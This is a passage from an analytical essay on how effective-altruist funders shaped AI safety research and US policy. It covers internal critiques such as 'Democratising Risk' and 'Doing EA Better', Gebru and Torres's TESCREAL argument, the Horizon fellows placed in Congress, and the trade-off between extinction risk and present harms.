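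*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) classes the study by Ahmed and colleagues as an ethnography and takes from it a warning that a community which relies on trust and reputation may come to think alike. It objects that the study sets no minimum standard for good research, and proposes rules such as requiring researchers to share their materials so that outsiders can check claims.

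The study appeared in a special issue on AI and power whose editors criticise the whole industry. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes their view that a few rich industrialists appear to constrain what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, mainstream computer science is not a neutral standard for judging AI safety, because its journals and conferences also have powerful patrons.

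### Cremer and Kemp's critique

In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published the best-known complaint from inside the field, the paper *Democratising Risk*. They had come to think that much of the methodology in existential risk research "made no sense", as Cremer recalled in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), and hoped their criticism would make room for other approaches.

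Cremer and Kemp criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they considered the original and by far the most influential approach to existential risk. It defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's long-term potential, usually understood as a vast, technologically advanced civilisation. They objected that this builds a moral view into what looks like a scientific measurement. Two people could agree about what will happen and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe. To someone who values virtue, freedom or equality above growth, they wrote, it is unclear why a long future without industry would be abhorrent.

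Cremer and Kemp questioned the assumption that nobody can stop a dangerous technology. Researchers who hold it favour "differential technological development", which means slowing harmful technologies and speeding up protective ones. Cremer and Kemp did not see why this was more feasible than bans and moratoriums. If no one can stop advanced AI, funding safety research is an obvious response. But if governments could stop it, a funder might do more good by campaigning for them to do so.

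Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum found weaknesses in the paper. One complained that it tried to cover too much, often asserted that objections existed without arguing for them, and ignored the published replies. The same reader asked how a more democratic process would represent future generations, who cannot vote, and answered the remark about a future without industry by saying that nearly half of all children would die young in it. These are reasonable objections to the paper's arguments for its alternatives. They weaken its point about definitions less, because the reader's answer is also a moral judgement about which futures are acceptable.

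### What happened to the paper and its critics

Cremer's announcement of the paper, also called *Democratising Risk*, attracted more attention than the paper did. She wrote that the published text was version 28, and that more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half chosen because they would probably disagree. She said the authors had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors". Some reviewers had argued well and improved the paper. Others had alleged that the authors had bad intentions, and some had tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. Senior scholars had told the authors privately that people who criticised central figures in effective altruism could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

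Cremer reported that scholars feared the funders, but not that any funder had threatened anyone. "We don't know if these concerns are warranted," she wrote.

Funders replied in the same discussion. MacAskill said he was sorry the authors had worried about money and offered to help pay for detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Another grantmaker promised not to hold such criticism against the authors or their institutions, and a third wrote that whoever had warned them did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds also wanted to fund critiques.

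Researchers' fear of criticising a funder and the funder's reassurances can both be sincere. Suppose a researcher gets nearly all her income from one funder and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that she will lose her next grant if she publishes a critical paper. If the paper is useful, everyone in the field benefits a little, but she alone may lose her job. She could sensibly stay silent even though the funder would probably have welcomed the paper. A funder that provides so much of the field's money therefore discourages some criticism without intending to. A second source of income would reduce this problem more than promises on a forum do.

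In January 2023, about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, published *Doing EA Better*, an anonymous essay of more than 20,000 words. They admired the movement's willingness to accept "shallow" critiques, such as a proposal to rate some programme 12 per cent higher, but thought it resisted "deep" ones, which suggest that its basic methods or leading figures are wrong. They also wrote that members mistook seniority and "value-alignment", meaning agreement with the movement's usual set of beliefs, for expertise.

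Some of the essay's examples are easy to check. On the Effective Altruism Forum, an established user's vote could count for 10 or even 16 times as much as a newcomer's, so two downvotes worth 9 points each could outweigh 13 single upvotes and leave a comment at minus 5. The forum also hid comments with very low scores. Another example is an entry to a contest for criticism of the movement. Its writer, who used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career, warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. The entry won nothing, and Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed soon afterwards.

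Both critiques mix facts of this kind with conclusions that nobody outside can confirm.

| Claim | What outsiders can check | What rests on testimony or inference |
|---|---|---|
| People tried to stop Cremer and Kemp's paper | Cremer's signed account | Who they were and what they wrote |
| Critics risk losing funding | Critics' use of pseudonyms, and funders' public denials | Whether any funder has punished a critic |
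| Money is too concentrated | Open Philanthropy's large share of the grants | Whether more funders would have produced better research |
| The forum favours orthodox views | The unequal votes | Whether they bury good arguments |

A lack of deep criticism is particularly hard to interpret. The essay attributes it to fear, but there would also be little criticism if most researchers were satisfied, or if the best critics had no interest in the field. Karnofsky had the same difficulty explaining why AI experts said so little about MIRI, and he eventually asked some of them. Someone independent of the funders could similarly survey researchers in confidence.

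Open Philanthropy later gave prizes to sceptical essays on AI risk, which is some evidence against the charge of intolerance. But most of that criticism was shallow by the definition in *Doing EA Better*, because it disputed probabilities and dates without questioning the method.

### Experts used when they agree

*Doing EA Better* also criticises the movement's standard of evidence. It says that members treat informal blog posts by well-known effective altruists as settled knowledge, although the writers often have little relevant training and did not intend their posts to be used this way. It also argues that the movement has almost entirely ignored disciplines that have studied related problems for decades, such as disaster risk reduction and science and technology studies. It notes that even importance, neglectedness and tractability, the criteria behind very large grants, have received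 little peer review.

The critics also accuse the movement of a double standard. When Russell warns that AI might threaten humanity's survival, members point out that he wrote the textbook on AI. When equally distinguished earth scientists, such as Tim Lenton or Johan Rockström, give a similar warning about the climate, members cite the more moderate Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) against them. The critics doubt that an equivalent panel on AI would have agreed with most prominent effective altruists.

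This is a good objection to using Russell's reputation as proof. It is a weaker objection to the funders' choice of AI safety over climate change, which they could defend on neglectedness alone, however dangerous climate change might be.

### Why researchers stayed outside the journals

People who work in AI safety have several answers to the demand for peer review. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, which discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, collects many of them from interviews. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Reviewing is also unpaid and often bad, and one leading conference condemned reviewers who passed the work to ChatGPT.

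Most machine learning researchers publish papers before review, and speed is a good reason to do so, but it does not explain why someone would never submit a paper at all. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities about this and heard three main reasons: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write a machine learning paper, and they were too busy or nobody wanted to do it. The first two are close to an admission of the insularity that critics complain about.

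The universities share the blame. According to Krueger, until quite recently most academics dismissed researchers who worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, compared the suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A young researcher who chose the subject in 2016 therefore risked an academic career. Industry also offered better computers, access to the best models and far higher pay. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Federal agencies had little interest in the work, so non-profits turned to donors who already feared advanced AI.

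These pressures can explain the separate system even if nobody wanted to avoid scrutiny, but the system still has drawbacks. Researchers who study language in computer science departments have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the main academic conferences and so rediscover existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the recent enthusiasm for that subject misguided and blamed it on Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. He may be wrong about the subject's value, but when the same few people influence both jobs and grants, a topic may become popular because they favour it rather than because of its results.

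Another answer is that forum members criticise work quickly and harshly. Hoffman's attack on the OpenAI grant, Garfinkel's doubts about the classic arguments and the objections to Cremer and Kemp all appeared online, where anyone could read the replies. Forum members gave *Doing EA Better* 261 points even though it called their voting system unfair. Journal reviews are usually secret, and a typical reviewer would not have checked Carlsmith's six probabilities as thoroughly as the reviewers Open Philanthropy paid.

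Forum criticism, however, has two weaknesses compared with journal review. Readers choose what to comment on, so a post may draw many comments but none from the specialist who could spot its flaws, whom an editor could seek out. Writers can also ignore comments, but they have to answer a journal's reviewers if they want to be published. Open Philanthropy addressed the first weakness in 2016 by sending MIRI's papers to computer science professors, whose lukewarm reviews helped reduce the grant. Funders could have commissioned such reviews far more often without waiting for a journal.

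### How thin the academic base remains

Another reply is that the academic base was never as thin as it looked, because much ordinary research already bears on safety. How far this is true depends on how AI safety is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simplest definition, which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. A study of biased hiring software would then count. The paper observes that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations tend to talk about the field.

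Roytburg and Miller give the best recent count in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists followed by a language model to identify 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 (2.8 per cent of all the papers collected) matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. The yearly total for the two fields rose from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

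The field is large compared with 2014, when two institutes did most of the work, but small compared with machine learning. The count leaves out journals, company reports and unreviewed papers, so it misses much of what safety researchers read. It also includes work on robustness and security that would exist even if nobody had worried about human extinction.

Safety researchers and ethicists seldom write together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of the collaborations that Roytburg and Miller classified were between people on the same side. If researchers had chosen collaborators without regard to the divide, the figure would have been about 51 per cent, given each side's share of the collaborations. The split has an intellectual basis, since safety researchers tend to ask how to control a system, while ethicists tend to ask whose interests it serves. Some ethicists also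 think that speculation about extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms.

Other results in the same study make the gap look narrower. Just over half of the authors with two or more papers had published work that matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two sides. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of this concentration comes from how scientists collaborate in general.

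Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found a more basic sign of weakness when they compared AI ethics and AI safety publications in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They took 1,770 ethics papers from that field's two main conferences, but found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to safety. For safety, they instead combined 383 papers from an earlier review with 1,397 from the websites of selected laboratories and researchers, including MIRI, FHI and Russell's centre. Almost four-fifths of the safety papers were therefore included because someone already considered their writers part of the field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that this way of collecting papers may bias the sample.

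The abstracts of the two groups have nevertheless become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. Both groups now discuss unreliable benchmarks, systems that nobody can interpret, and the lack of good regulation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound similar, which would exaggerate the trend.

The grants account for only part of the growth. Academic interest rose as the technology advanced, and after ChatGPT's release students could see for themselves that AI mattered. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, have grown about twentyfold in three years. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. The early grants probably mattered most because they prepared a few people, such as Hadfield-Menell, who could supervise the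 students who came later.

The papers' subject matter also limits how far they support the funders' original decision. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the safety papers by the risks they address. The largest group concerned poorly designed or poorly tested systems, with problems such as bad modelling choices and programs that fit their training examples too closely. A smaller group included weapons development and political destabilisation. Research on badly designed systems is useful, and some of it may one day help to prevent a disaster. But researchers can do it without taking any position on whether AI is likely to disempower humanity, so more such papers would not help a funder judge whether Carlsmith or Thorstad was closer to the truth.

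## Critics of the funders' influence on research and government

Carlsmith and Thorstad disagreed about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, but critics outside the field have been more concerned with how the funders' money affected research and politics. They argue that it drew attention away from people AI already harms and gave a few donors too much influence over public policy. They also object that people with technical skills were deciding questions that everyone should have a say in.

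### Gebru on AI's present harms

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020. She had co-written a paper arguing that the biases of large language models came from a choice to put speed before safety. According to TIME, she lost her job after refusing to take her name off the paper, though Google says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

In November 2022 Timnit Gebru published an essay in *Wired* titled "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'" (listed in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*). As an AI researcher, she told MIT Technology Review in *Inside effective altruism*, she found it "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good means working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that could do nearly any intellectual task. She thought people wanted to justify putting billions of dollars into a science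 fiction scenario while others were starving. She also distrusted attempts to calculate the single best thing to do, because they reminded her of mistakes that machine learning researchers warn one another about.

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a longer argument in the journal *First Monday*. They asked why so many organisations were trying to build AGI, and traced the goal to seven overlapping movements, which they abbreviated as TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that the acronym was a practical necessity because Bostrom, like many other people in the story, had ties to several of the movements.

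*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the history given by Gebru and Torres. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and Gebru and Torres argue that the later movements inherited the eugenicists' obsession with intelligence and many of their discriminatory attitudes. This history is a good reason to ask whose lives the movements' members have in mind when they talk about humanity's future, but it doesn't establish whether advanced AI is dangerous. Eugenics also shaped statistics, as an article linked from DAIR's page describes, and people still use statistics.

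The label also groups people with opposite aims. The wealthy figures on Jaiswal's list include Tallinn and Moskovitz, who paid for work on AI's risks, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants companies to build AI as fast as they can. Gebru and Torres see less of a contrast, because people who hope for an AGI paradise and people who fear an AGI apocalypse both treat the technology as the most important thing in the world.

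Gebru and Torres make a stronger argument about testing. Engineers test a product against the job it has to do, so nobody can write an adequate list of tests for a system that its maker says can do any job. Steinhardt had made almost the same point in the essay behind Open Philanthropy's 2015 report, when he compared a general-purpose agent with a bridge. The funders concluded that researchers should work out how to make such systems safe, while Gebru and Torres conclude that engineers should stop trying to build them and make tools with a defined purpose. They add that talk of future safety lets companies present themselves as humanity's protectors while selling unsafe products. The grant to OpenAI is the hardest for the funders to defend against such criticism, because OpenAI was free to spend it on building AI.

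### Whether distant risks crowd out present ones

Concern about AI's future risks could displace concern about its present harms among voters, lawmakers, researchers or donors, but the best test of this covers only the general public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant read five headlines about AI as a threat to human survival, five about its current harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. All participants then rated what AI might do.

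The headlines about survival raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about current harms, which participants thought more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, readers of the survival headlines rated the impact of current harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggested distraction, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher. The 95 per cent margin of error for that result runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a big distraction effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

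Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study read five headlines once, which is very different from following the news for years. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions, whereas Gebru was complaining about money. A donor who spends more on one danger has less left for the other, even if voters can worry about both.

The evidence about lawmakers is less direct. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the claim that talk of extinction distracts from current harms largely unsupported, because attention to those harms held steady or grew as such talk spread. California's governor, for instance, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes. Campos and Schiff observe that AI ethics has been unusually successful for a new field in getting governments' attention, and that official AI strategies very commonly have long sections on it. But ChatGPT made every AI topic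 more prominent, and present harms might have received even more attention without the talk of extinction.

Roytburg and Miller counted almost equal numbers of safety and ethics papers at the computer science conferences they studied, so safety did not displace ethics in that field. Luke Kemp, who wrote *Democratising Risk* with Cremer, told MIT Technology Review that a few important funders share a particular ideology and select, perhaps unconsciously, the ideas that appeal to them, so researchers have to "speak that language" to advance. His complaint is about which ideas about catastrophe get money, which a count of papers on each subject would not show.

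A fair comparison for the donors' own money is what they would have funded instead. Open Philanthropy was weighing AI safety against bed nets, pandemic preparedness and farm animal welfare, and research on biased hiring software was not an obvious next choice. Gebru's remark about starving people is therefore a better account of what AI safety grants probably displaced than the more common complaint that they took money from AI ethics.

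Experts' concerns do not divide neatly into present and future risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent), the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so even the top concern got only about twice that. However, the question covered just five years, and longtermists care about a much longer period.

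### Funded fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) relays the details. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation (Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young), and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who sat on a committee with plans to license AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. This was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay people to work in government.

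Many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics also feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to distant dangers and so delay rules that would restrain the companies immediately.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trained and placed the fellows, grew out of CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Jason Matheny founded in 2019, mostly with Open Philanthropy's money. Remco Zwetsloot ran a CSET team that studied how the United States could find the scientists and engineers to lead in AI. While helping to hire CSET's staff, he saw that people who understood the technology seldom had policy experience, and that few programmes would train them. He describes the result in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy provided almost $3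 million for a first class of fellows in 2022. They trained part-time for about ten weeks before they and the host offices chose one another. Most fellows earn a base salary of $105,000.

CSET's research only partly fits the critics' account. A study of how America can lead in AI does not focus on extinction, and it might speed up the technology's arrival if policymakers act on it. CSET probably contributed more to the funders' presence in Washington through its people than through its research. Matheny went on to run the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation, and Zwetsloot started Horizon.

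Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off". He said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want its fellows to bring about a particular policy. These rules are sensible, but they leave the funder some influence over which subjects get attention. Most of the fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, the fields behind two of the main catastrophic risks that Open Philanthropy focuses on. One had helped run the government's free Covid test programme, and others had worked on checking AI tools for fairness. An office that receives a free AI specialist will probably do more work on AI, even if nobody tells the specialist what to think.

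### Presence and influence

The fellows were probably not placed at random. If twelve of them had gone to twelve of the 100 Senate offices at random, the chance that Heinrich, Rounds and Young would each get one was about 1 in 700. But the funder may not have planned this, because senators who lead on AI have the most use for someone who understands it.

In late 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* looked for effects on policy, mainly on the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. Many effective altruists support these controls.

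| What reporters found | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Fellows worked for the senators leading on AI (Lazzaro) | Presence, with an opportunity to influence |
| Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee mentions "supporting export controls" (Washington Examiner) | Work towards a policy that the movement favours |
| Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and introduced a bill putting American chip buyers ahead of foreign ones (Washington Examiner) | Presence; his office did not say whether the fellow had shaped the bill |
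| Matheny told RAND staff in October 2023 that their analyses had informed export controls and a coming White House action (Washington Examiner) | A claim of influence by someone with a reason to make it |

Matheny's statement is the strongest evidence of influence in the table, but it concerns RAND's research, not Horizon's fellows. None of the four findings identifies a provision that would be missing from American law without a fellow. The overlap on export controls is also weak evidence, because national security hawks want them for their own reasons. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) describes the executive order that President Biden issued that autumn as covering civil rights and job disruption as well as biosecurity and the monitoring of AI training. Even if RAND did shape the order, it still addressed present harms.

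Critics disagree about whose interests the fellows are supposed to serve. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Banks's office is a poor example of this, because while the fellow was there it worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters questioning the dealings in China of Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker. The former OpenAI employee in Blumenthal's office is a better example of Stretton's concern, since an established company can more easily afford a licence than a new competitor can.

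Horizon told the Examiner that its fellows span the political spectrum and that host offices decide what they work on. It has placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI. But many fellows receive government job offers when their fellowships end, so a grant for a year or two can have much longer-lasting effects. Good Ventures gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023, about four times its seed funding.

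The funding was small by Washington's standards. Lazzaro notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times Open Philanthropy's first grant for the fellowship. But a fellow already works in the office where a lobbyist would have to request a meeting. Critics can object to this arrangement without proving that a fellow changed a law. Judges likewise step aside from cases in which they have a financial interest, whether or not anyone can show that it would have altered the verdict.

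Donors other than Open Philanthropy also funded efforts to influence AI policy. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) describes several new groups. Open Philanthropy funded one of them, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, through another organisation. Eric Gastfriend, an entrepreneur, was paying for Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. Anonymous donors from technology and finance had started the AI Policy Institute, which had already met two dozen lawmakers. Outsiders can't examine these anonymous gifts as they can Open Philanthropy's grants.

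Money does not guarantee influence. In 2022 a political committee set up by Bankman-Fried spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former Future of Humanity Institute employee who was running for Congress in Oregon. According to MIT Technology Review, the large amount of expensive advertising made local people suspicious of Flynn, and he lost the primary.

### Technical skill and authority

Fellows are useful to politicians because they know about technology, and the funders' sociological critics ask how far that kind of knowledge should count. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, compare how effective altruists claimed expertise in three areas. They combine separate studies of neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat (grown from animal cells) and the transhumanist movement, and their material on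 AI safety comes from the last of these. They draw on documents, observation and 217 interviews, 40 of which were carried out for the comparison.

In tropical medicine, effective altruists mostly paid to distribute existing treatments, but they ranked the diseases their own way. Specialists used "neglected" for certain diseases that received less money than malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. Max Dalton, who had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had no experience in the field, put all of them in one category because malaria and the others were still underfunded compared with other diseases. His choice was reasonable for a donor comparing charities, but it removed the distinction specialists used the term to make.

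Effective altruists funded cultured meat research, started companies in the field and worked at them. Scientists and entrepreneurs welcomed the money but complained about dogmatism. One interviewee described non-experts justifying their spending with "some little, tiny equation". Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, was more modest, praising a cultured meat organisation but calling its own estimate of the group's cost-effectiveness too speculative.

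The funders set out to create the AI safety expertise they thought was missing. Taillandier and colleagues think Karnofsky decided by entrepreneurial intuition, as an investor might. A graduate student in computer science told them he had at first rejected the arguments about AI because they seemed to conflict with what he knew of machine learning. He changed his mind and decided to work on the problem because of a moral argument from population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with the value of future people.

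Taillandier and colleagues conclude that the movement's apparently rigid criteria leave much room for the intuitions and values of self-taught people, and found that effective altruists often admitted this. One interviewee said that very large expected values were "kind of like magic numbers". Interviews are much better evidence of how people justify their choices than of whether the choices were right.

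Their comparison is most useful for showing how easily each field can correct its mistakes. In 2012 the charity Giving What We Can lowered its estimate of the value of deworming after reviewers found errors in the figures behind it, and GiveWell later dropped one of the main deworming charities from its list. Companies that make cultured meat will find out whether people buy it. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe may wait decades to learn that they were wrong, so they need outside criticism more than people who rank deworming treatments do.

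Campos and Schiff point out that campaigners on climate change and animal welfare presented their causes early on as social problems, whereas AI safety began as a technical problem for an elite. The technical approach made sense if the main obstacle was a gap in computer science. It also gave the funders less reason to explain themselves to the public or find out what the public wanted.

### Recruitment at elite universities

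In July 2023 the *Washington Post* published an article on how Stanford and similar universities had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the article's description of the danger as "a purely hypothetical risk", and critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. The first objection is weak because every catastrophe is hypothetical until it happens. The comparison to religion is more serious if students hear the argument only from people who want to recruit them.

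Student groups supplied some of the people who later worked on policy. Matsakis reports that Gastfriend co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard. Daniel Colson, who leads the AI Policy Institute, once co-directed a project to start such groups at every college. Banks and consultancies also recruit heavily at elite universities, and success in recruiting does not show that a group's view of the world is correct.

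"Fixated" exaggerates the views of ordinary students, at least at Harvard. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same statement. The surveys differed in timing and setting, and the voter poll was for Colson's institute, which campaigns on the issue. Still, Harvard's students do not seem to have been unusually worried. Recruiters did not need to persuade most of them, because a few dozen graduates can staff several think tanks.

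### Accepting the danger and disputing the priority

Many of these objections apply even if AI is dangerous. Suppose $100 million of research would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and the same money spent on bed nets would save 20,000 lives at $5,000 each. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the research would save 8,000 lives in expectation, so the bed nets are better. The research is far better if everyone who might live in the future also counts. An AI expert can help estimate the reduction in extinction risk, but has no special authority on whether to count future people.

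*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that people should not dismiss existential risk entirely, but questions ranking it first. It warns that wealthy people in the global North may try to prevent future suffering while ignoring suffering that already exists. Wang recounts that Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, asked around the time of the Bletchley Park summit whether explicit deepfakes from an abusive partner were not "existential" for the woman they depicted.

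The funders' best reply is that extinction would also kill that woman and everyone in the global South. If the research lowered the risk by one in 100,000 instead, it would save 80,000 people alive today in expectation, four times as many as the bed nets would. Critics who accept an estimate like that cannot base their case on the neglect of living people, but they can still object to the way a few donors made the decision for everyone else.

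Farhad Ebrahimi, who runs a foundation that funds climate campaigns, told MIT Technology Review that donors should let the communities they want to help set their own priorities. This is difficult with AI because the community is the whole world. Opinion polls do not establish the public's priorities. Most American voters in the 2023 poll called extinction risk a global priority, while Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought current harms were more likely. Neither group had to divide a budget.

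Private donors do not normally need permission to choose a cause, although tax relief gives the public some stake in what they do. The case for public consent is much stronger when donors pay people who help to write laws. A critic could therefore accept Open Philanthropy's grants to Russell's centre at Berkeley and still want Congress to pay for its own AI specialists. Zwetsloot largely agrees with this remedy. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships alone are not a long-term solution and that the government needs this expertise permanently on its own staff.
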